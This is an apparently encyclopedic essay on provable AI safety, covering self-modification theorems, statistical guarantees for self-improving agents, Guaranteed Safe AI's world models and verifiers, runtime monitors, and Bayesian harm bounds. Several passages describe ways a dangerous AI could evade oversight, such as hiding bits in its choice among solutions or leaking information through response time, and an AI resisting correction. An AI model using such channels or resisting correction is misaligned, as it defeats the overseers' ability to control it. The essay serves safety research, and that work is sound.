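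Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy lists what to do in every possible situation. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another policy that produces the same outward behaviour without it. For instance, a robot might pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits and then act as the modified robot would have. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

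Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because nobody could build a powerful agent that works out its response to every situation in one calculation. They prove a second theorem for an agent that decides one situation at a time, but it needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response in only one situation and must not force any further modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call the results mathematical sketches, and say that such theorems are a long way from giving practical advice.

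Both theorems are about whether an agent would want to change its goal. An agent that sees no advantage in changing its goal can still change it by accident while rewriting itself to run faster, which is the kind of risk the 0.999 calculation was about. An agent that "never strictly prefers" a modification can also still make one to which it is indifferent.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* raises a similar possibility for "heuristic estimators", procedures that turn arguments short of proof into numerical estimates. An estimator could perhaps trust itself, meaning that it would change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even before being given the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, because the estimate is open to revision. But such an estimate can also be wrong, and an AI that approved 10,000 rewrites based on these estimates would again face a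 separate chance of error at each one.

Recent work accepts this drawback and tries to limit it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a fixed period. This is more realistic than a proof for all time, but an AI that expects to operate indefinitely would have to renew the trust each time the period ended. A time limit doesn't avoid Löb's theorem either, because logicians have proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

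### Replacing the proofs with statistics

The calculation with 0.999 assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the permitted risk shrink with each rewrite. A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its utility. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test and sets an error budget for the whole sequence of rewrites. With a budget of 1%, the machine could accept a 0.5% chance of error on the first rewrite, 0.25% on the second, 0.125% on the third, and so on. These chances always total less than 1%, so the probability of ever accepting a rewrite that isn't an improvement stays below 1% however long the process runs.

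This weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because it shows that independent errors need not accumulate to near certainty. But each rewrite needs stronger evidence than the last. On that schedule, the twentieth rewrite is allowed an error chance of only about one in 100 million, and the machine will reject many good rewrites for lack of data. A schedule that tightens more slowly delays this problem but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the amount of testing required, and their demonstration was too short to check the error rate over a long run.

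Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, which is a weaker standard than limiting the chance of ever accepting a bad update. Their method, TRUST, compares the current agent with a proposed new version on a sample of tasks, and accepts the new version once the evidence passes a threshold. The threshold depends on how much of the error budget is left and how many updates the system has already accepted. Reusing the same test questions can make updates look better than they are, so TRUST applies a correction, and the guarantee depends on that correction being large enough.

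The researchers tested TRUST on agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows while the underlying language model stayed the same. The tasks came from two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. When a simple rule accepted any update with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates made the agent worse. With TRUST, the figure was 2.78%. The largest drop from an earlier peak in performance also shrank, from about 5 percentage points to 0.05. TRUST still accepted enough useful updates that the agents improved by 24.84 points on average and finished ahead of those that used stricter statistical rules.

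Accepting some harmful updates works very well for improving performance, because a later update can make up for a bad one. It would be a terrible way to handle changes to an AI's goal. At a rate of 2.78%, 10,000 accepted updates would include 278 harmful ones, and one harmful change to the goal might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The scores also don't measure whether the goal has changed, since an AI with a different goal could go on answering the questions correctly. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky had already argued that statistical tests are unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals.

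*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses methods related to Rice's theorem, a general limit on deciding what programs do, to argue that self-reference creates a kind of failure that no improvement in the measure of success can remove. It recommends restricting the machine to a finite set of proposed changes and to evaluations of limited length. These limits would suit a controller choosing among a hundred settings much better than an AI free to write any successor.

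### Objections

A proof that an AI will keep its goal does not make the AI safe if the goal is wrong. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the reasoning of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. MIRI reasoned that a very capable AI will reshape the world to maximise its utility function and people will be unable to stop it, so it is crucial that the function be "reasonably harmonious with what humans want". Karnofsky doubted that this was a sound basis for safety. If the function contains a mistake, a proof that the AI will never change it guarantees that the mistake is permanent. Other critics added that people could no longer correct such an AI by telling it to stop.

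Defenders reply that designers don't need to write human values into the program directly. They could define the goal as whatever people would want if they understood the situation better, and leave the AI to find out what that is. They could also make accepting correction one of the properties the AI preserves. Demski and colleagues list this among the uses of their work, because an AI that trusts its human overseers, in the paper's sense of "trust", has no incentive to interfere when people try to modify it.

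These replies show that a permanent goal doesn't have to be rigid, but they don't define the goal. "What people would want if they understood the situation better" is no easier to put into a formal language than "good for humanity", and the theorems about tiling leave the goal or utility function unspecified. MIRI has conceded that friendliness seems much harder to specify than security or safety because it involves a lot of philosophy.

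Even if someone did write the definition, the AI could still do harm through ignorance, because Yudkowsky's theorem covers only whether the AI tries to act well to the best of its knowledge. His supporters can say that an AI that tries to avoid harm will look for gaps in its knowledge and be careful where a mistake could do serious harm. They can add that it will know much more when it acts than its designers knew when they wrote the proof. But this reply depends on the AI learning well enough before its first irreversible mistake. The theorem could establish that the AI follows a good learning rule, but not that it will get the right evidence in time.

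A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to derive, from the numbers that make up a modern AI, the description Yudkowsky's theorem requires, in which the goal, the learned model and the search for actions can be told apart. The tank's owner can read the 47-degree rule in the controller's program. Developers of a modern AI instead adjust billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs score well, and no goal is written anywhere in the result.

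MIRI suggested in 2013 that early advanced AIs might consist of several layers, and that only the top one, which controls the rest, would need to be simple enough for proofs. Jilk's objection to verified decision-makers applies here, because the top layer would depend on unverified software for information about what is happening. Others hope that AI will soon do much of the mathematical work. That would help with finding proofs and perhaps with inventing the definitions, but even a better theorem prover would need a precise statement of what it would mean for a particular network to "try to be Friendly", and at present there isn't one.

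One commenter on the 2013 post doubted that the work would be relevant. The commenter wrote that a self-improving AI might resemble Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's logical agents, but it might equally resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. With perhaps ten billion possible models, the commenter thought that work on any one of them was very unlikely to matter, and that it would be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI looked like.

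Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least lets people say what it fails to do. He compared the paper to a description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give it is confused about the game. This is a fair defence of the paper as mathematics. The commenter has so far been closer to the truth about its practical relevance, because the AI systems companies later built don't choose their actions by searching for proofs. The obstacle would matter again if people asked a future AI to prove that its successor is safe before building it.

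### From "provably correct" to "No"

People dispute how much Yudkowsky originally promised. In October 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published the clarification that now includes the 2005 comment. He wrote that nobody can ever build an AI that is provably friendly in the strongest sense, because the specification or the proof may be wrong. Cryptographers had already learned this from "provably secure" systems that attackers broke. Proofs give more confidence than people would otherwise have, and they complement testing. Muehlhauser added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly", and that he had found no example of Yudkowsky using it.

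A year later Muehlhauser added some passages that a reader had found. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. That December he described programmers who create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and said this was the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. So the critics had some basis for the association. But the December passage, like the 2005 comment, is about an AI's changes to itself, and Yudkowsky didn't promise there a proof that the world will turn out well.

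The clarification sums up MIRI's position in the slogan that an AI might work if its makers have proved it correct, and definitely won't if they haven't. The first half is modest and well supported, but the second is much stronger, and the article doesn't establish it. The argument from accumulating errors comes closest, but it depends on the AI rewriting itself frequently, irreversibly and without supervision, and an AI might be dangerous or safe for reasons unrelated to rewriting itself.

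By 2025 Yudkowsky had stopped presenting proof as the way forward. That year he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. On the book's website, they answer the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* with "No." They write that it is probably impossible, even in principle, to literally prove that a superintelligence will be good, because people might be wrong about how the real world works. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack that changes a computer's memory without writing to it. They add that even if such a standard could be met, meeting it probably wouldn't be worthwhile, and that they approve of society taking justified risks.

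This contradicts the earlier work less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a proof about outcomes, but *Knowability of FAI* had also rejected one, using cosmic rays as its example where they use Rowhammer. They don't discuss a proof about what an AI tries to do, and they don't withdraw the argument about rewrites. Their view of the prospects for Friendly AI has changed, though. In 2008 Yudkowsky described how programmers with enough insight might build one. In their 2025 answer, he and Soares offer no such plan. They say that people are so far from being able to make a vastly superhuman AI friendly that building one now would predictably kill everyone. They compare the situation to a car careening toward a cliff, where the driver's first job is to stop.

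## The view that harm can be bounded within a model that admits uncertainty

An AI that provably tries to be good can still do harm through ignorance, so some researchers want to prove something about the harm itself. They agree with sceptics that nobody has a complete description of the world. They propose to represent what is unknown as ranges and probabilities in the model, then prove an upper limit on the chance of harm, which will be higher the less the modellers know.

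*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this approach its name. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. They want developers of dangerous AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4% a decade.

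### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification.

In the paper's notation, π is the AI's policy, a rule that turns everything observed so far into a choice of next action. The world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ turns a policy and a world model into a number between 0 and 1, which could be the highest chance of harm that the model allows. A certificate might then read

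ψ(π, m) ≤ 0.00001.

If the world behaves in one of the ways m allows, this policy causes harm with probability at most one in 100,000. That limit is for society to choose, ideally through collective deliberation.

This certificate doesn't mention the AI's goals, so nobody has to find them inside a neural network. A network that nobody understands can propose a plan, but the plan is carried out only if the verifier passes it.

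Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if someone managed to build it:

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models, partly machine-made, which people test or fully audit | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical law; at 5, no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
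| Specification (0 to 7) | None, the impressions of human judges, or plain-language rules that another AI interprets | Hand-written rules for a few properties, or logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; at 7, everything humans might want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | Tests, from improvised ones to automated attacks | Searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | A known limit on what the search has missed, or a proved bound on the chance of failure; at 10, a proof short enough for people to read |

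The top grade of world model suits properties that don't depend on the surroundings, such as whether a program computes greatest common divisors. Harm depends on the surroundings, so a theorem about harm usually has to use a lower-grade model. Engineers can mix grades within one system, modeling the sensors rigorously and the people nearby more loosely.

The middle grades of verifier can underestimate risk, as Nora Ammann, one of the original paper's 17 authors, explains in the fullest reply to the critics, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A search that would eventually converge on the right answer may miss a whole way of failing if someone stops it early, so its estimate of the risk can be too low. The original paper's definition of a "guaranteed safe" system admits such estimates, although it adds that strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or above. Dickson's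 complaint that an estimate is not a guarantee is fair for verifiers below grade 8.

### A draught and a sticking switch

The heater shows how uncertainty enters a model. Suppose the room has a draught that nobody has measured, and that it can warm or cool the water by up to 0.5 degrees a minute. The water now gains between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees a minute with the heater on, and loses between 0.5 and 1.5 with it off. The old rule, which allows heating only at 47 degrees or below, no longer keeps the water at 49, because 47 + 2.5 = 49.5. It does keep the water at or below 50:

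- If the controller turns the heater on, the water was at 47 or below, so it ends the minute at 49.5 or below.
- If the controller leaves the heater off, the water was at 50 or below and cools by at least 0.5.

An owner who insists on 49 can lower the switching temperature to 46.5. Either way, nobody has to find out whether the draught blows steadily, comes and goes, or depends on who opens the window.

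Ammann describes sound overapproximations like this one as accurate but not exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50" can be perfectly accurate without giving the exact temperature. This answers Dickson's demand for complete starting data, because a modeller needs such data to make an exact forecast but often doesn't need it to set a limit.

Now suppose the owner knows only that the draught changes the temperature by at most 1.5 degrees a minute. With the heater off, the water may gain half a degree a minute. Starting from 45, it could pass 50 soon after the tenth minute whatever the controller does, so nobody can prove any switching rule safe for indefinite use. The real draught may be too gentle to overheat the tank, but a proof has to cover every draught in the range. To make a proof possible, the owner could measure the draught more carefully or fit a valve that lets in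 cold water.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. They say that a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would be out of reach, and would itself amount to a general AI. The modeller can instead list possible actions for each person, without assigning probabilities, and require the verifier to check them all.

Other kinds of ignorance do call for probabilities. Suppose the heater's switch can stick at "on", and the owner knows only that the chance of this is somewhere between 0.1% and 1% in any hour. The owner has no grounds for choosing a figure within that range. Economists and philosophers call this *Knightian uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty to which no single probability can be assigned. The model then holds the whole set of probabilities. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one fault in ten hours lies between

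1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1.0% and 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

With the smaller draught and a working switch, the water provably stays at or below 50, so the chance of overheating in ten hours is at most about 9.6%. Treating every value in the range as equally likely would give a 5.3% chance of a fault. That may be a better guess, but it depends on an assumption the owner can't defend, while the 9.6% limit holds for every value in the range.

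Whether the hours are independent hardly affects this result, since ten hours at 1% each can't add up to more than 10%. Independence matters much more when engineers add backup parts. With two switches in series, the heater stays on only if both stick. The upper limit on the risk drops to about 0.9% if the switches fail independently, but it may still be 9.6% if the same damp corrodes both.

The 1% also has to hold whatever the AI does. A controller that flips the switch every few seconds could wear it out, and a hostile one might do so deliberately. Omohundro makes a similar point about engineers' models of steel beams, which stop being reliable if an adversary can tamper with how the beams are made. The world model in the formal definition takes the AI's action as an input, so it can represent these effects, but only if the modeller has thought of them.

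### Monitors, time limits and backup controllers

All these bounds fail if the draught leaves its assumed range. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a runtime monitor like the one already described for the tank. Switching off a moving car's controller after an alarm would be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup that can take over and bring the system to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup has a smaller specification and its own world model, which assumes less about the road.

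Ammann describes a design, the black-box simplex architecture, that relies on a backup at all times. An advanced controller, which may be an AI that nobody understands, makes the decisions, and a simple baseline controller serves as the backup. The verifier checks only whether the baseline controller could still rescue the system after the AI's next move, not whether the AI will always behave safely.

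In the tank example, the baseline controller keeps the heater off. Suppose the heating element stays hot for a while after it is switched off, so the water can warm by up to 1 degree in the first minute and then cools by at least 0.5 degrees a minute. Water at 49.5 degrees just after heating is within the limit, but it may exceed the limit by reaching 50.5 even with the heater off. Just after a minute of heating, the water is therefore recoverable only if it is at 49 or below. Since a minute of heating adds up to 2.5 degrees, the gate should let the AI heat only when the water is at 46.5 or below. This check covers two minutes, one under the AI and one under the baseline controller. Repeating it before every decision keeps the tank within the limit for as long as the model holds.

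This is a good answer to the objection that guarantees will cover only short periods, but it depends on a baseline controller that can always recover. With the draught of 1.5 degrees, turning the heater off isn't enough, so the design also needs the cold-water valve. It is hard to say what the equivalent of the valve would be for an AI that negotiates contracts or publishes research, because nobody can take back a message that people have already read.

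Developers can also license the AI for a fixed period and require a new proof before it continues. Dalrymple and colleagues show why this helps. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000 per minute, that minimum probability is 99.9% over ten minutes but only 87% over a day. The value of ε has to come from outside the proof, so the result is only as reliable as that value.

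In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called runtime monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but this certificate holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is.

A monitor also has limits. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider a car turning left across traffic while something blocks the driver's view of the pavement. The crossing is most likely empty, but the decision should depend on the unlikely case that a pedestrian steps out. If the model cannot represent hidden pedestrians, making its probabilities more accurate won't help it account for them. Ma and colleagues propose that the car check, before each move, that its observations are fresh, that the model applies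 to the situation and that a backup action is still feasible. If any check fails, the car should creep forward to see more, wait, or give up the turn. They offer this as a research direction and have not yet tested it. The checks would catch a written assumption that was no longer true, but they could still miss a danger that nobody had thought of.

### Bounds that are true but useless

A modeller can always make a model sound by making it looser. "The chance of harm is at most 100%" is true of every machine. If the tank's owner knows only that the switch sticks with a probability of up to 50% an hour, the bound over ten hours is 99.9%. Researchers call such bounds *vacuous*, and the critics' main technical objection is that sound bounds on a capable AI in the real world will nearly always be vacuous. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that anyone can produce useful ones "risible".

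Omohundro gave a small example of how computed bounds can be wider than the true range. The function f(x) = x − x is always 0. But if x is somewhere between 0 and 1, a program that tracks only ranges doesn't account for the two x's being the same number, so it computes a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1. Splitting the input narrows this range. Treating 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately gives −0.5 to 0.5 for each, and using a hundred equal pieces gives −0.01 to 0.01. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so cutting each of 100 inputs into ten pieces gives 10^100 combinations.

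A large neural network repeats this kind of arithmetic billions of times. Another researcher answered Omohundro that such ranges become extremely wide even for tiny networks on toy tasks, and that tracking every dependency between the numbers would take exponentially long. Omohundro replied that better theorem provers could find much tighter bounds, but conceded that bounding a large network directly may not be fruitful. He proposes that the network write a simple program or control rule for the job and prove that this meets the safety requirements. A network that can't do this "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The other researcher thought that an AI under this restriction would almost certainly be too weak to compete. Ammann agrees with Omohundro about what the proof should cover, and says that the guarantees were never meant to apply to the weights of large models.

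This removes one source of looseness, but the model of the surroundings can be just as loose. For example, the designers of a self-driving car might assume only that a pedestrian can run at up to 3 metres a second in any direction. This is close to true and doesn't require predicting how people will behave. But somebody standing 2 metres from the car's path could be in front of it within 0.7 seconds, so the car would have to crawl past every person on the pavement. For the car to drive at a normal speed, the designers have to assume that pedestrians won't leap into the road, which is true of most people but not all.

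A guarantee can also be vacuous because it is too general. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) considers agents that people can give any of a huge range of goals. A guarantee that covers every goal can be no stronger than the guarantee for the hardest one, so a few hard goals make it vacuous. The paper proposes certifying only the parts of the agent's implied world model that its behaviour shows to be accurate.

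Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to people who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This conclusion seems hasty, because an AI needs to predict only what happens along the path it has chosen, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path the AI might take. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret.

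Proponents of this view argue more convincingly when they point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that building a world model at least requires people to write those beliefs down. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. But people have to ask that question to build a world model too, and others can then inspect their answer and use a computer to check what follows from it. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on how much of the danger the model can describe.

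### Human psychology

Ammann says the framework is meant for AIs that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. One commenter thought the framework clearly couldn't handle this, and asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of a human mind.

Ammann's reply to critics offers part of an answer, which is to restrict what the AI can say. A dangerous AI might hide a message in its solution to a problem. For instance, its choice among eight equally good engineering designs can carry three bits of information. So the designers ask for a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the designers can settle for a limit on how many bits the choice carries.

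Another commenter turned this into a model of psychology, which assumes that nobody can corrupt a person with fewer than N bits and lets people use the AI at most N times. The commenter noted that nobody knows a safe value for N, and that a thousand bits in a minute may be more dangerous than the same thousand over a year. The commenter added that the AI might also send extra information through its response time or power use, and that those leaks would need their own proofs.

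The scheme is sound if N is right, and it shows that one can bound an influence on people without understanding them. But it rules out most of what people now use AI for, because an essay or a conversation has no unique correct version. Designers could ask for the alphabetically first program that does a job, but then the AI would have to prove that no earlier one works. The commenter who raised this problem asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks with provably unique solutions, and Ammann replied without giving an estimate. Unique solutions also affect people who use them. An AI that designs the only bridge meeting a specification sends just one bit through its answer, but the bridge itself still affects the people in the town where it is built.

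### Defining harm for a biology laboratory

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below some default level of well-being, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a medical AI withholds a drug and the patient stays ill, although the drug would have worked. The AI has caused harm if the default is the health that patients normally regain with treatment, but not if it is the illness the patient arrived with. The definition doesn't specify the default, so whoever writes the specification has to choose it. Dalrymple and colleagues call applying this definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

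Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the paper, challenged its defenders to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt. Esvelt, a biologist, works on altering wild species and on preventing pandemics, so the same experiment might look like a threat or a defence depending on its purpose and on who learns the results. Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine.

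Ammann answers that the specification can mark out states that the system must never enter, separately for each application, without capturing everything people value. A second specification can cover usefulness. In the simplex design, the first specification need only require that the baseline controller can still recover. Other AI systems can search a draft specification for loopholes by generating cases where its verdict is surprising. Ammann adds that most approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people mean and what they write, and that a formal specification can at least be inspected, unlike the effect of written principles on a chatbot's training.

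These replies work well for a power grid, where engineers already have limits on voltage and frequency, but they don't solve Hatfield-Dodds's exercise. A laboratory could forbid a list of organisms, but a list can't distinguish a vaccine study from an attack that begins with the same steps. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This makes doing nothing the default, but then an AI that withholds the drug can't have caused harm by this measure, because it has done nothing.

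### DNA synthesis

One dispute about specifications concerns machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, imagined terrorists using AI to design a virus. They wrote that in a safer world, synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, took this to mean that such a proof would require predicting a new virus's effects by simulating whole human bodies.

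Ammann replied that this level of detail would be necessary only for an exact forecast, such as how many times a patient will cough. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could model whether any protein the virus codes for could interact with any protein on the outer membrane of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. A virus with ten proteins, tested against 3,000 kinds of protein on human cells, would require 30,000 of these simulations, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

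This improves on Dickson's version and is a good example of a coarse model that may be enough, but making the model sound is harder than it looks. HIV usually attaches to one protein on the cell, called CD4, and then needs a second one before it can get in. A program that checked only whether each pair of viral and human proteins allows entry on its own could therefore pass HIV as safe. Ammann's more detailed plan would flag sequences according to how strongly their proteins bind to those on human cells. This should catch HIV, but would also block a larger number of useful products. To deal with those, Ammann suggests preparing antibodies against each flagged protein, refusing to make the sequences for which no antibody works, and monitoring the environment for the rest. Ammann says that this is beyond current capabilities. The specification also covers only infection of humans, so it would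 have to be extended to toxins, and to viruses that attack crops or that might later mutate.

Omohundro answered differently, writing that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else, even if an AI tries to subvert it. That is much more feasible than proving a sequence safe, because the proof concerns the machine and not the human body. But this proposal doesn't quite match the 2023 paper, which also said that biochemical design AI would not synthesise designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", so Dickson had some reason to read it as he did.

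*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains two more versions: a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and an AI that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. So the two sides were often arguing about different theorems. A list of permitted or forbidden sequences needs a model of the machine, and people decide what goes on the list. A permitted list protects against new viruses but stops new research until the board approves it, while a forbidden list lets research continue but doesn't block pathogens that nobody has listed. Only the risk bound could be used to assess a new sequence without people classifying it first. Dickson's doubts about biological models still apply to that version, though with less force than if it needed a simulated body.

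### Where the method fits

Ammann acknowledges that the method has limits. It suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out over large numbers. It isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. It also doesn't try to give an AI good goals. Ammann intends it for AIs that are too dangerous for today's safeguards but can't discover and exploit new laws of physics, which would make the world model false.

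These concessions narrow the scope of the 2024 paper, whose examples included a household robot that provides help "ensuring no harm comes to humans" and an agent that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. The remaining applications are electricity grids, supply chains, the management of research projects, software and hardware. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields when they argue that the method is feasible, but dangerous general AI when they argue that it is needed. Ammann answers that the benefits of many narrow applications accumulate, because verified power grids, water supplies and software would leave a hostile AI, or a person using one, with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. That is plausible, but making the world harder to attack does not bound the harm that a general-purpose AI might do by other routes.

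Later work has mostly examined what a world model needs before it can support a safety claim. Most world models that companies now build are learned from data and judged by how well they predict. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors can also enter through the sensors, memory, planning or updates. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives a reason based on the difference between correlation and causation. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car if visibility drops, which the correlation doesn't establish.

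*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four co-authors, 2026) proposes models that record causes, probabilities and fixed constraints together in a machine-checkable form. The models describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely, so the same model can be used to analyse hazards before a car is built and to monitor the car on the road. In the paper's self-driving examples, the method helps to identify hazards and derive requirements. This is useful groundwork for a certificate, though it doesn't yet supply a bound on harm.

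The largest effort to build the whole framework is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. Dalrymple started the programme, and Ammann now directs it. It has shifted towards general tools for verification, and ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes this change to the speed of AI progress. Ammann's 2026 thesis still aims for a modelling language that handles both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and for certificates that cover a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. The first applications are in cybersecurity, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. For climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are uncertain, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

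## Bounding harm when the model of the world is learned from data

In the tank examples, people wrote the model of the world and chose its ranges. An AI that learns from observation could instead keep many theories of the world, drop those that fit the data badly, and judge each action by the remaining theory that predicts the highest chance of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which this method puts an upper limit on the real chance of harm.

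They describe a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the others may outvote that member. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability cannot exceed it.

Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability. Multiplying this by the probability that the theory gave to the observed data, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives its *posterior* probability. Suppose the tank's owner has three theories about how often the heater's switch sticks, and then sees it work for 100 hours:

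| Chance of sticking in an hour | Prior | Posterior after 100 hours without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 71.2% |
| 1% | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 0.002% |

Averaging the theories' risk estimates, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives a risk of 0.36% an hour. If the 1% theory is true, the true risk is nearly three times that. An owner who ignores only the 10% theory and takes the higher estimate from the other two gets 1%, which does not understate the risk in that case. It is hard to know how improbable a theory must become before the owner can safely ignore it.

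### Independent data

The simpler of the paper's two main results makes four assumptions:

- The theories can be put in a list, which may be infinite.
- The true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero.
- No two theories on the list make identical predictions.
- The observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

The posterior of the true theory then tends to 100%, and after some finite number of observations it is the most probable theory and stays so. (Strictly, this happens with probability 1.) The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior, P, by the probability of harm it predicts, h, and picks the theory c with the largest product. Once the true theory t is the most probable,

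P(c) × h(c) ≥ P(t) × h(t) ≥ P(c) × h(t),

so h(c) ≥ h(t). The chosen theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. In the table, the 1% theory has the largest product.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. It's also unrealistic to assume that observations are independent when an AI learns while it acts, since what it sees depends on what it has just done.

### Why the true theory stays credible

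The other result drops the independence assumption and allows theories that make identical predictions. It still assumes that the list of theories includes the true one, with a prior above zero, and that the posteriors can be calculated exactly. Its bound holds from the first observation.

Let p be the true theory's current posterior. For each possible next observation z, let T(z) be its probability according to the true theory, and M(z) the average of all the theories' probabilities for it, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule,

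new p = p × T(z) / M(z), so 1 / (new p) = (1/p) × M(z) / T(z).

The observations really occur with probabilities T(z), so the average value of the new inverse is

Σ T(z) × (1/p) × M(z) / T(z) = (1/p) × Σ M(z) ≤ 1/p.

The last step holds because the sum includes only observations that the true theory allows, and their values of M(z) add up to at most 1. So the inverse of the true theory's posterior is a *supermartingale*, meaning that it never rises on average.

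A coin toss illustrates the cancellation. The true theory is that the coin is fair, and a rival theory is that it has a 90% chance of landing heads. Each theory starts with a probability of 50%, so the inverse of the true theory's probability is 2. Heads lowers that probability to 35.7% and raises its inverse to 2.8, while tails raises the probability to 83.3% and lowers its inverse to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected inverse after the toss is the average of 2.8 and 1.2, which is still 2.

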